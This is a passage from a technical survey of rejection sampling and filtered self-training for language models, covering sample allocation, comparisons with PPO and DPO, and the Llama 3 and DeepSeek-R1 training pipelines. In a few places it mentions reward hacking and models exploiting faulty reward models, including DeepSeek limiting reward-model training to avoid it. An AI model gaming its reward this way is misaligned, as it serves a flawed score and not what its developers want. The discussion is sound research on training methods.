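|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | almost 100% | 28.8 | 44 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 3.2 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 28% | 0.3 | 4,000 |

If engineers keep every correct answer, the easiest prompt in the table supplies about 29 training examples and the prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 supplies about 3. A larger N makes it more likely that a hard prompt gets at least one correct answer, but the ratio stays at 9 to 1. ReST-EM's cap narrows the gap only by discarding correct answers to the easy prompt.

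*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that hard problems are severely underrepresented in the part of MetaMathQA built from the MATH training problems. MetaMathQA is a widely used public dataset whose solutions came from GPT-3.5. MATH problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 5, and level 5 is the largest group. But sampling had produced no correct solution for 51.1% of the level 5 problems, and solutions to level 5 problems made up only 10.5% of the new data.

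### Sampling until hard prompts have enough answers

Tong and colleagues' remedy was to keep sampling. They tried two targets for the number of correct solutions:

- Uniform: 40 for every problem.
- Prop2Diff: a number proportional to the share of wrong answers in an initial sample, with 192 for the hardest problems and at least one for the easiest.

Sampling for a problem stopped after a maximum number of attempts. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, wrote all the solutions. Each dataset had about 590,000 examples, including a comparison dataset built by drawing the same number of samples for every problem. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after fine-tuning on each dataset.

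| Fine-tuned model | Equal sampling | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

On the MATH test set alone, Prop2Diff added almost 7 points for the two weakest models. On the easier GSM8K, it lowered all four models' scores by about a point. The two stronger models gained only about a point on average. Tong and colleagues think their pretraining had already included so much mathematics that more solutions to the same problems helped them little, and that new problems would help more.

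These results are less encouraging for self-training than the headline figures. For Llama and Mistral, the method was distillation from a specialist model. DeepSeekMath 7B is the closest case to self-training, because a further-trained version of it wrote the solutions, and DeepSeekMath 7B had one of the smallest gains.

The comparison also fixes the number of training examples but not the number of samples drawn. Tong and colleagues drew about 150 million samples, which took 160 GPU-days, and much of that time went to the last few hard problems. With at most 2,048 attempts per problem, over 90% of problems would reach the Uniform target after about 5 million samples. This would take about six GPU-days at their reported speed of 35,000 samples per GPU-hour. They suspect that such a dataset would work almost as well, but they left testing this for later. They also checked only final answers,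 so with thousands of attempts per problem, some of the solutions they kept may have reached the right answer by guessing.

Tong and colleagues found that adding a guarantee of one correct solution per hard problem to equal sampling did not significantly improve results on MATH. Guaranteeing each easy problem one solution in Prop2Diff, however, raised GSM8K accuracy by about 8 points when the training set was small.

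Removing easy prompts before the main round of sampling shifts the balance toward harder ones with less compute. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) made four attempts at each of 45,792 problems, kept the 32,737 with at most one correct answer, and then sampled eight solutions to each of those. Four attempts give only a rough measure of difficulty, since a problem with a pass rate of 0.5 would be kept 31% of the time. But this method is very unlikely to keep a problem that the model nearly always solves.

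### Allocating samples by gradient variance

DART-Math samples until it reaches a set target. In *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) instead fix a budget of $T$ samples. Their method, GVM-RAFT, aims to divide this budget among prompts so that the training gradient is as precise as possible.

Let prompt $i$ have pass rate $p_i$ and receive $n_i$ samples, so that it yields $p_i n_i$ correct solutions on average. Let $G_i$ be the typical size of the gradient from one correct solution, which measures how strongly training on it would change the weights. The variance of the estimated gradient is then at most

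$$\sum_i \frac{G_i^2}{p_i n_i}$$

For a fixed total number of samples, this sum is smallest when adding one sample to any prompt would reduce it by the same amount. Then $G_i^2/(p_i n_i^2)$ is the same for all prompts, so $n_i$ is proportional to $G_i/\sqrt{p_i}$. Harder prompts and prompts with larger gradients therefore get more samples.

Taken literally, this rule would spend most of the budget on prompts that the model can't solve or whose recorded answer is wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore give less weight to prompts with very low pass rates, which changes the allocation to

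$$n_i = T\,\frac{G_i\big/\sqrt{p_i+\alpha\,p_i^{\,1-\beta}}}{\sum_j G_j\big/\sqrt{p_j+\alpha\,p_j^{\,1-\beta}}}$$

with $\alpha=0.001$ and $\beta=2$. Suppose two prompts have pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1, equal gradients and 64 samples between them. The easy prompt gets about 17 and the hard one 47. They yield about 15 and 5 correct solutions, compared with 29 and 3 under equal sampling. GVM-RAFT therefore corrects only part of the imbalance that DART's Uniform target removes.

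Nobody knows $p_i$ and $G_i$ in advance, so the method estimates them from a pilot sample of 8 to 32 solutions per prompt, and repeats this about every ten updates as the model changes. The pilot matters more than the penalty term. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the allocation starts to fall only when the pass rate drops below 0.032, and the lowest non-zero pass rate that a pilot of 32 can measure is 1/32, or 0.031, so in practice the penalty does little except cut off prompts with no correct pilot solution. With a pilot of eight, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 is cut off 43% of the time, even though the formula is supposed to favour such prompts.

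Yao and colleagues tested the allocation on RAFT++, a version of RAFT with PPO's importance weights and clipping. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by a little over three points, from 36.4%. Almost half of this gain came from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose only from 49.06% to 49.13%. Adding the allocation to GRPO raised accuracy by 2.3 points for the small model and 0.8 for the larger one, so the benefit isn't limited to filtering methods.

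Yao and colleagues also report that the small model learned two to four times faster, measured in update steps. That measure leaves out the pilot, which in these runs drew as many samples as the main allocation. If generation takes most of the time, the pilot could cancel a twofold saving in steps. When they plotted accuracy against the number of samples used, larger samples brought no clear advantage, and they conclude that small pilots and budgets are enough.

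### More samples from a weaker model

Another way to get more correct answers from a fixed budget is to sample from a cheaper model. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so if solutions are equally long, the same compute buys

$$N_{\text{small}} = \frac{P_{\text{large}}}{P_{\text{small}}}\,N_{\text{large}}$$

samples, where $P$ is the number of parameters. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, used this ratio to compare Google's Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. They drew 30 solutions per problem from the smaller model and 10 from the larger one, kept those with the right final answer, and fine-tuned three models on each dataset.

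On MATH, the smaller model's samples solved 6% more problems and contained 125% more distinct correct solutions per problem. A manual check also found that the share of solutions reaching the right answer by wrong reasoning was 7 percentage points higher. All three fine-tuned models still did 2% to 6% better, in relative terms, with the smaller model's data, and an automatic judge found that they used faulty reasoning no more often. Even the 27-billion-parameter model did better when trained on the smaller model's solutions than on its own.

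Researchers had usually drawn the same number of samples from the larger and smaller models. When Bansal and colleagues did this, training on the larger model's data gave better results. This helps explain why, in the earlier ReST-EM work, the smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the larger one's solutions than from its own. Singh and colleagues had not adjusted for the extra compute needed to sample from the larger model.

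The case for sampling many solutions from a cheap model is strongest where a reliable checker can remove the bad ones. Without a checker, over 65% of the solutions from either Gemma model had wrong answers. A language model acting as judge reduced this to about 25%, but training on the larger model's data still gave slightly better results. When trained on unfiltered samples from Gemini 1.5 Flash, another cheap model, two of the three models did better with five solutions per problem than with 35, probably because the larger set contained more wrong solutions. Results on programming tasks were also mixed.

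### Keeping more than one winner

Fine-tuning on a single winner per prompt can make a model's output less varied. The policy's entropy, $-\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x)$, measures this variety. In the earlier example with two correct answers, C and D, the ideal fit to all the correct samples has an entropy of 0.56 nats, while a perfect fit to one kept answer has an entropy of zero.

The loss is smaller if engineers choose which answer to keep at random and the prompts are similar, because the model will then learn C's method from some prompts and D's from others. Always keeping the shortest or highest-scoring answer removes this benefit, since that rule tends to select the same kind of answer for every prompt.

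Measures of variety capture different things. Distinct-2 pools the responses to all test prompts, so a model that always gave the same answer to a given prompt could still score well. Entropy describes the responses to one prompt, but it also rises when a model words the same solution differently. For checkable tasks, one can count distinct correct solutions per prompt, as RFT did by comparing lists of equations.

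Pass@k is useful because it responds only to variety that leads to correct answers. If $c$ of $M$ samples are correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{M-c}{k}\Big/\binom{M}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples picked from the $M$ are all wrong. A model that always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves every problem half the time. But pass@8 is 50% for the first and 99.6% for the second, so only the second would give a filter correct answers to almost every problem.

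Bansal and colleagues tested whether keeping several correct solutions per problem helps. Using the 30 samples per problem from the 9-billion-parameter model, they compared keeping all the correct solutions with keeping one for each solved problem. Both datasets covered the same problems, but the first had about 11 distinct solutions for each. All three fine-tuned models did better with the full set. Keeping one correct solution from 30 samples was better than drawing a single sample and keeping it if correct, which covered fewer problems. Extra copies of the same solution help much less, as RFT's removal of near-duplicates had suggested.

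*MusaCoder* (2026) describes a system meant to keep the variety without the copies when training a model to translate PyTorch code into kernels, the small programs that run on a graphics processor. An early version kept only the best working kernel per prompt, and the model's samples became less varied. The final version clusters all working kernels by similarity and picks representatives to form a pool of 4 to 8 per prompt. It ignores speed when choosing them, so slower designs can survive. Each epoch, training draws at random from every prompt's pool, which preserves different implementations for the reinforcement learning that follows.

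## Comparisons with PPO and DPO, 2023 to 2024

The RAFT and ReST papers both reported beating PPO, though there are doubts about the PPO run in each. Over the next year, other researchers ran their own comparisons, and some tried to measure what is lost when a filter deletes the low-scoring candidates. Several of them call filtered self-training "expert iteration", a name from research on game-playing programs.

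### Simulated preferences

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm*, a cheap test bed for preference training in which language models replace human annotators. They prompted GPT-4, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 in 13 ways to compare pairs of responses, and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. They repeated the main experiments with human comparisons.

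Every method started from LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on 10,000 instructions. For filtered self-training, the team ran a single round, sampling 16 responses to each of 20,000 further instructions and fine-tuning on the best ones. The table shows how often judges preferred each model's response to text-davinci-003's on 805 test instructions.

| Method | Simulated feedback and judges | Human feedback and judges |
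|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| SFT on the preferred response in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Filtered self-training, one round | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Best-of-N, no further training | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| DPO | 46.8% | not tested |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |

With human feedback, filtering gained only 1.4 points over SFT, which could be chance, since each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. PPO gained 10.8. Filtering also scored five points below best-of-N, although both used a reward model to pick the best responses. Most of that gap probably arose when the model was trained to imitate those responses. Dubois and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of this step is why more complex algorithms such as PPO may be useful.

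PPO was also faster. It peaked in less than two hours on eight A100 GPUs, after 40 to 80 steps of 512 responses each (about 20,000 to 41,000 responses in total). The filtering method took about four hours to generate 320,000 responses and up to another hour for fine-tuning.

However, filtering was at a disadvantage because it ran for only a single round, while the RAFT paper spread a similar number of prompts over 10 to 12 rounds. Longer responses may also have helped PPO. Human annotators preferred the longer of two responses 62% of the time, and in the human-feedback experiments PPO's responses averaged 683 characters after 40 steps, compared with 458 for filtering and 278 for SFT.

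### Grade-school mathematics

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, found a different ranking when a checker supplied the reward. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K and on SVAMP, another set of word problems. In each round of filtering, they sampled 96 solutions per question, kept the distinct correct ones, and fine-tuned the original model again on them. PPO sampled four solutions per question at a time.

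They also tried return-conditioned training, which keeps failures but labels them. It labels each step of a solution good if at least half of the sampled continuations reach the right answer, and bad otherwise. The model trains on both kinds of step, and at test time it receives the "good" label before each step.

| Method | GSM8K after SFT, 7B / 13B | GSM8K without SFT, 7B / 13B | SVAMP without SFT, 7B / 13B |
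|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41% / 48% | 5% / 3% | 6% / 5% |
| Filtered self-training | 48% / 53% | 31% / 40% | 58% / 69% |
| PPO | 44% / 51% | 32% / 41% | 44% / 51% |
| PPO with an added reward model | 46% / 51% | 29% / 38% | 43% / 51% |
| Return-conditioned training | 45% / 51% | not reported | not reported |

Filtering beat PPO clearly on SVAMP and narrowly on GSM8K after SFT, but PPO was a point ahead on GSM8K without SFT. After SFT, PPO reached its best accuracy with about 60,000 sampled solutions, while filtering used roughly ten times as many. Both still took about a day because PPO's memory use slowed generation and forced smaller training batches.

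Havrilla and colleagues suspected that filtering didn't need 96 solutions per question, so in the experiments without SFT they cut the number to four. On GSM8K, filtering then took more rounds but used about as many samples in total as PPO. Its final score was a few points lower than before, which put it a few points behind PPO.

The team attributes the similar results to neither method exploring much. An SFT model stopped after half its training could solve 76% of GSM8K test questions at least once in 96 attempts. After full SFT, the 7-billion-parameter models reached 80% with filtering and 77% with PPO. Both methods mostly taught the model to find on its first attempt answers it could already find within many attempts. Mathematics, like translation, also has no random outcomes for PPO's critic to average out.

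Labelling the failures didn't help much. The return-conditioned model often wrote valid steps after a "bad" label, so it had not learned what the labels meant. In AlpacaFarm, a similar method that labelled whole responses as preferred or rejected won 32.4% of simulated comparisons, fewer than the SFT model.

Havrilla and colleagues think PPO does better on human preferences because its KL penalty and clipping limit the exploitation of a faulty reward model, whereas filtering has no such protection. They cite the ReST paper in support, although that paper's experiment favoured ReST. AlpacaFarm's results also fit the explanation poorly. A single round of best-of-16 allows little overoptimization, and best-of-N did better with similar reward scores.

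### RSO's acceptance rule

DPO makes direct use of the losing response. It starts from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the best policy $\pi^*$:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The loss for training a reward model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$ gives a loss that needs no separate reward model:

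$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The pairs usually come from whichever models produced the preference dataset. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* argues that they should come from $\pi^*$ instead. Its method, RSO, obtains them by rejection sampling in the statistical sense.

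The ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, so the smallest valid constant $M$ is $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/Z$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. The probability of accepting a candidate is therefore

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

Again $Z$ cancels, so the acceptance rule depends only on the rewards. Suppose three candidates have rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0. With $\beta=0.5$, RSO accepts them with probabilities of 1, 0.37 and 0.02. With $\beta=0.05$, the second candidate's probability falls to 0.00005, so RSO keeps almost only the best candidate. Ordinary best-of-N filtering is the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, which means trusting the reward model completely. A $\beta$ of 0.5 gave the highest win rate among values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5.

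RSO draws 64 candidates per prompt from the SFT model and accepts eight. It computes $r_{\max}$ from the candidates it has not yet accepted, so the eight follow $\pi^*$ only approximately. The eight are then paired, the reward model labels the winner in each pair, and the policy trains on the labeled pairs.

The RSO experiments all used a 770-million-parameter T5 model and included one-round versions of RAFT and ReST. The table shows how often a PaLM 2 judge preferred each model's response to the reference response.

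| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| ReST, threshold 0.7 | 34.4% | 15.6% |
| RAFT | 53.8% | 25.0% |
| DPO, existing human-labelled pairs | 67.7% | 24.0% |
| DPO loss, pairs sampled from the SFT model | 69.0% | 39.6% |
| RSO with the DPO loss | 71.9% | 41.0% |

RAFT and the DPO loss on pairs from the SFT model both trained on that model's samples, ranked by a reward model. The DPO loss also used the losing responses, which raised the win rate by about 15 points over RAFT on each task. The acceptance rule added only 2.8 points on summaries and 1.4 on dialogue. On dialogue, DPO with existing pairs did slightly worse than RAFT, so losing responses helped far more when they came from the SFT model.

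Human ratings showed a larger benefit from the acceptance rule. On summaries, raters chose RSO's response as the best of three 48% of the time, compared with 21% for DPO on existing pairs and 10% for pairs sampled directly from the SFT model. The raters did not evaluate RAFT or ReST, and one round is a poor test of these methods because their original papers used several rounds or several thresholds.

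### Fresh samples and negative gradients

PPO draws fresh samples and also lowers the probability of bad responses, which Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) call a negative gradient. Their paper, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested these two features separately. RAFT and ReST use fresh samples without a negative gradient, while ordinary DPO has the negative gradient but learns from a fixed dataset.

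To vary freshness, the team changed how many responses the model generated before each set of updates, while keeping the number of responses per update fixed. When the reward model favoured very short responses, which the starting model rarely wrote, PPO learned faster with more frequent sampling. Freshness made little difference when the target was the average length in the training data. With a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm's data, fresher samples raised the score from a separate gold reward model for both reward-weighted regression and REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method.

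With a fixed sampling budget, fine-tuning on best-of-N winners improved when each sample was used for two updates instead of one, but too much reuse hurt it. PPO did about as well with eight passes over the samples as with one. Tajwar and colleagues explain that SFT on old winners pulls the model back toward the policy that generated them, while samples that have become too far off-policy don't affect PPO's updates.

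Tajwar and colleagues also compared methods on fixed data. Those with a negative gradient learned faster than those that only raised the probability of good responses. This is compatible with the earlier result that negative rewards leave the expected policy gradient unchanged, because that result covers only the first update on fresh samples. Sampling new responses during training and using a negative gradient both helped most when good responses were rare under the starting model, and their benefits added together. If good responses are already common, they think plain supervised training may be enough.

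### Finding the wrong step

A wrong solution to a mathematics problem may contain many correct steps. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) tried to find the steps that caused the failure, and measured the benefit by how many extra training problems would give the same improvement.

In one study, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems similar to those in GSM8K and MATH, along with solutions. The researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, DeepSeekMath and Llama 2, on different amounts of this data. They then sampled 100 solutions per problem from the fine-tuned models, kept up to four correct ones, and trained DeepSeekMath's base model on those. This worked as well as supervised fine-tuning on twice as many problems. Even with one solution per problem, training on the model's own solutions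 beat training on the larger models' solutions by more than a point. The base model had assigned its own solutions higher probabilities, so they were probably easier to learn without memorization.

Training on more correct solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it could raise the error rate. Setlur and colleagues attributed this to steps that were wrong or irrelevant but didn't prevent a correct final answer. To test this, they inserted steps that usually led the model to a wrong answer into solutions that still ended correctly. A model trained on these solutions performed worse than the one that had generated the samples.

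Standard DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions did not improve on SFT either, even after tuning. It lowers the probability of a wrong solution as a whole, including its good steps. Per-step DPO targets the error more precisely:

1. Sample eight wrong solutions to each problem.
2. From the end of each step, sample several continuations and estimate the chance that the best of five would reach the right answer.
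3. Find the first step at which this chance is lowest, and cut the solution off there.
4. Train with the DPO loss to prefer a correct solution to the shortened wrong one.

A step's advantage $A_i$ is the change it makes to the chance of success. If the chance is 0.8 before a step and 0.1 after it, the advantage is −0.7. Setlur and colleagues prove that, for pairs drawn in a particular way, the DPO loss has the same optimum as

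$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\,e^{A_i/\beta}\Big]$$

where $y_i$ is now a whole step of reasoning. This is reward-weighted SFT with a separate weight for each step. The four-step procedure only approximates the pairs that the proof requires.

Per-step DPO matched SFT trained on eight times as many problems. Because the error rate fell slowly with the number of problems $D$, roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, eight times the data cuts errors by only about 27% and 10%, respectively. Per-step DPO also needs many more samples. For eight wrong solutions of six steps each, even five continuations per step would mean 240 extra generations per problem.

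### The case for each side

Havrilla and colleagues stress that filtering is simple to run, and they used the same settings for it as for ordinary SFT. PPO needed a low learning rate and a large separate branch for the critic, with its gradients kept away from the policy. It also needed a substantial KL penalty, without which the model collapsed after about a hundred updates. The best sampling temperature depended on the starting model, and a high temperature often made the pretrained model collapse. Filtering also uses less memory, which lets engineers generate many more samples in the same time.

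The case for PPO and DPO is that they use information that filtering discards. Setlur and colleagues argue that adding more correct solutions cannot remove bad steps that the checker misses, while failed solutions can reveal them. Tajwar and colleagues add that maximum likelihood training shifts probability slowly because it spreads probability across all the good responses. PPO can concentrate on some of them and keep sampling from its latest policy. DPO falls between filtering and PPO. It uses failures without a critic or PPO's sampling loop, but it needs a reference model and suitable pairs of responses.

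### Why the verdicts differ

**Tuning.** AlpacaFarm tuned PPO's KL penalty separately for simulated and human feedback, but mainly tested one round of filtering. Havrilla and colleagues also worked hard to tune PPO, and still thought that changing its temperature during training might have improved it. The RSO comparison used the threshold of 0.7 from the original ReST paper without tuning it for the new reward model.

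Filtering generated several times more responses than PPO in both direct comparisons. It was slower than PPO in AlpacaFarm and about as fast in Havrilla and colleagues' experiments. Setlur and colleagues held the number of problems fixed, which makes sense if new problems are expensive, but their results are little help in comparing GPU time.

A method can look better when it is graded by the reward model used to train it. In the RSO experiments, training on existing summary pairs with the hinge loss instead of DPO's loss gave a higher win rate (86.9% against 84.4%) when the training reward model was the judge. When PaLM 2 was the judge, DPO had the higher win rate (67.7% against 60.5%).

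Noise in the preferences can also change how the methods rank. When Dubois and colleagues replaced their varied annotators with a single consistent GPT-4 prompt, overoptimization disappeared and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO. In the experiments with human feedback, overoptimization did occur and PPO did better than best-of-1,024.

### Which findings have held up

The best-supported claim is that fresh samples help. In the 2026 experiments with Qwen2.5, three rounds of filtering beat one round with triple the samples, and in work from 2025, sampling again each epoch reduced forgetting. Both results agree with the findings of Tajwar and colleagues.

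Later evidence also suggests that DPO on simple pairs of good and bad solutions is a weak way to learn from failures. In the 2025 coding experiments on ReST-RL, DPO on filtered samples gained far less than GRPO. Setlur and colleagues had found no gain from DPO on a different task with an older model.

In AlpacaFarm's simulation, DPO equalled PPO even though it learns directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. This result contradicts the paper's suggestion that a separate reward model might be important, which Dubois and colleagues based on the failure of two simple methods that also learned directly from pairs. PPO's lead over filtering on human preferences remains less certain, since the RSO comparison left out PPO, and Tajwar and colleagues mostly tested components of the methods in small or artificial settings.

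*Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (2024) cites but does not retest Havrilla and colleagues' finding that filtering performed as well as PPO or better. The finding came from models with at most 13 billion parameters, on problems they could often solve within 96 attempts. Havrilla and colleagues expected further progress to depend on better exploration, so harder problems and longer reinforcement-learning runs, such as those with GRPO from 2025 onwards, are a more demanding test.

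## Rejection sampling inside multi-stage training, 2024 to 2026

Developers of large models could combine filtering, PPO and DPO, which the comparisons of 2023 and 2024 had treated as alternatives. Meta had already run PPO after rejection sampling for the last version of Llama 2-Chat, and later developers made filtering one of several training stages.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describe in detail multi-stage training that includes rejection sampling. The last covers a Tencent model for robots.

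| | Llama 3, July 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the candidates | Latest chat model or a specialist | Model after a first stage of reinforcement learning | Model after a first stage of reinforcement learning |
| Candidates per prompt | Usually 10 to 30 | Several | 4 |
| Filter | Reward model picks the best | Correct answer, readable reasoning | Correct answer, sound reasoning, agreement among candidates |
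| Examples kept | One per prompt, before cleaning | About 600,000 | About 1 million |
| Next stage | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
| Times run | 6 | 1 | 1 |

As in the earlier ReST-EM, all three teams fine-tuned a pretrained model on the kept examples instead of continuing to train the model that had generated them.

### Llama 3

Meta sampled responses to prompts that its annotators had written while comparing models. It fine-tuned the pretrained model on the winning responses, along with other synthetic data and a little human-curated data, and then ran DPO. It repeated this process for six rounds, starting each with new annotations.

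The team also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and worked better, especially for following instructions. DPO trained the model on losing responses as well as preferred ones. The losing responses came mainly from the latest human comparisons rather than from those that rejection sampling had just discarded. The DPO loss also included an SFT term on the preferred response, with a weight of 0.2, partly to keep that response from becoming less probable.

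Sampling up to 30 responses per prompt from a model with 405 billion parameters takes a lot of compute. Meta more than doubled the sampling speed by using PagedAttention, a way of managing memory that lets all the candidate responses to a prompt share the stored computations for that prompt.

The reward model sometimes picked responses with bugs in their code. Many of these responses mixed code with prose or contained fragments not meant to run, so Meta couldn't test them simply by running them. Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 give each response up to two points, one for correctness and one for style, and kept only the responses that earned both. Benchmark scores then fell, mainly because the filter had removed too many of the hard prompts. Meta recovered the loss by revising the responses to the hardest prompts until they passed.

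Meta also found that self-training without a good filter has limits. Its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models improved a lot when trained on data from a larger model. But in early coding experiments, training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own output didn't help and could make it worse. The team then generated about a million coding dialogues in which the model's solutions had to pass automatic code checks and unit tests written by the model. When a solution failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first and later corrected. The error messages gave the model information that its own samples lacked, although model-written tests can also be wrong.

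### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base, using GRPO without any prior SFT and rewarding only correct answers and a required format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, which the reward did not discourage.

DeepSeek used filtering twice to fix this. The first time, the team sampled several solutions from R1-Zero for each of thousands of prompts and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model, then tidied the reasoning and translated it into the language of the question. SFT on this "cold-start" data taught a new model, built on V3-Base, to reason readably before its reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek says the set contained thousands of examples, while Lambert gives more than 100,000.

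The second time, DeepSeek sampled from the model that this reinforcement learning had produced. Simple rules couldn't check the answers to some of the new questions, so the team used DeepSeek-V3 to grade them against reference answers. It also dropped reasoning that mixed languages or contained code blocks or long paragraphs. The team then added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and software engineering, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set for two or three epochs.

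A second stage of reinforcement learning then ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used reward models for general helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 steps, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

Besides filtering out answers that mixed languages, DeepSeek rewarded the model during reinforcement learning for keeping to one language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding scores. When a model already produces some readable correct answers, filtering is a less disruptive way to get readable text because it only selects among them. Creating the fine-tuning data also took little compute, about 5,000 of the 147,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek reports for R1-Zero and R1 together.

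### DeepSeek's scores at each stage

DeepSeek tested the model after every stage. In the table, CNMO is a Chinese mathematics competition, Aider-Polyglot tests code editing, AlpacaEval 2.0 estimates which responses people would prefer, and C-Eval is a set of exam questions in Chinese.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Cold-start SFT | First reinforcement learning | SFT on filtered samples and other data | Final R1 |
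|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| C-Eval | 92.8 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |

The large SFT stage restarted from V3-Base, which had never been trained with reinforcement learning. The resulting model still did at least as well in competition mathematics and competitive programming as the model that generated its reasoning data, so SFT on filtered samples can transfer skills learned through reinforcement learning to a base model.

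It's less clear that the filtered samples improved those skills. The 4.1-point gain on AIME equals little more than one of the 30 problems. DeepSeek attributes the jumps on Aider-Polyglot and AlpacaEval to the software-engineering and general data it added at the same time. The C-Eval score dropped by 5.5 points and recovered only in the next stage. DeepSeek's comparison also doesn't include a model that went straight from the first stage of reinforcement learning to the second, so it doesn't show how much the SFT between them contributed to the final R1.

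Making R1's responses more readable may have lowered its scores on some benchmarks. R1-Zero beat the final R1 by 9.3 points on CNMO and by 75.8 to 71.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. However, response length may also explain the gap, because late in its training R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens per response, twice the limit in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning.

### Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0

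Tencent's model takes images and text and answers questions relevant to robotics, such as where to grasp a mug. The team first trained it on a few tens of thousands of examples of written-out reasoning, then improved its reasoning with GRPO.

The responses sampled during GRPO could have served as training data, but Tencent chose not to use them. They mixed correct reasoning with spurious reasoning, and they reflected the narrow range of outputs that a model produces at the end of reinforcement learning. The team also considered reinforcement learning an expensive way to cover many more questions. It therefore took a large pool of questions that had answers but no reasoning, and had the trained model produce four attempts at each. Three filters followed:

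1. The answer had to score above a threshold set for that type of task. For a box drawn around an object, for example, the score was the overlap with the correct box.
2. A language model graded the reasoning and rejected attempts that were incoherent, repetitive or not grounded in the image.
3. The team favoured questions on which the attempts agreed, as a guard against lucky guesses.

Using agreement to test reliability takes little effort, but it skews the data towards easy questions. If all four attempts had to be correct, a question with a pass rate of 0.9 would be kept 66% of the time and one with a pass rate of 0.5 only 6% of the time. Tencent describes a preference rather than a strict requirement, so the real effect is probably milder.

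The team fine-tuned the earlier pretrained checkpoint on the surviving reasoning and on direct answers to the remaining questions. They wanted the model to learn to reason at length without losing its ability to answer briefly.

In a final stage of reinforcement learning, Tencent trained two copies of the resulting model. One copy trained on tasks with continuous scores, such as pointing and estimating depth, which favour short and precise answers. The other trained on tasks with discrete answers, such as multiple choice, which tend to benefit from longer reasoning. Tencent then merged the weights of the two copies. The merged model averaged 65.6 on 38 benchmarks, compared with 61.2 for Qwen3.6-A3B, the strongest model of similar size in the comparison. These scores reflect the whole pipeline, so it is unclear how much the filtered data contributed.

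### Merging specialists through their data

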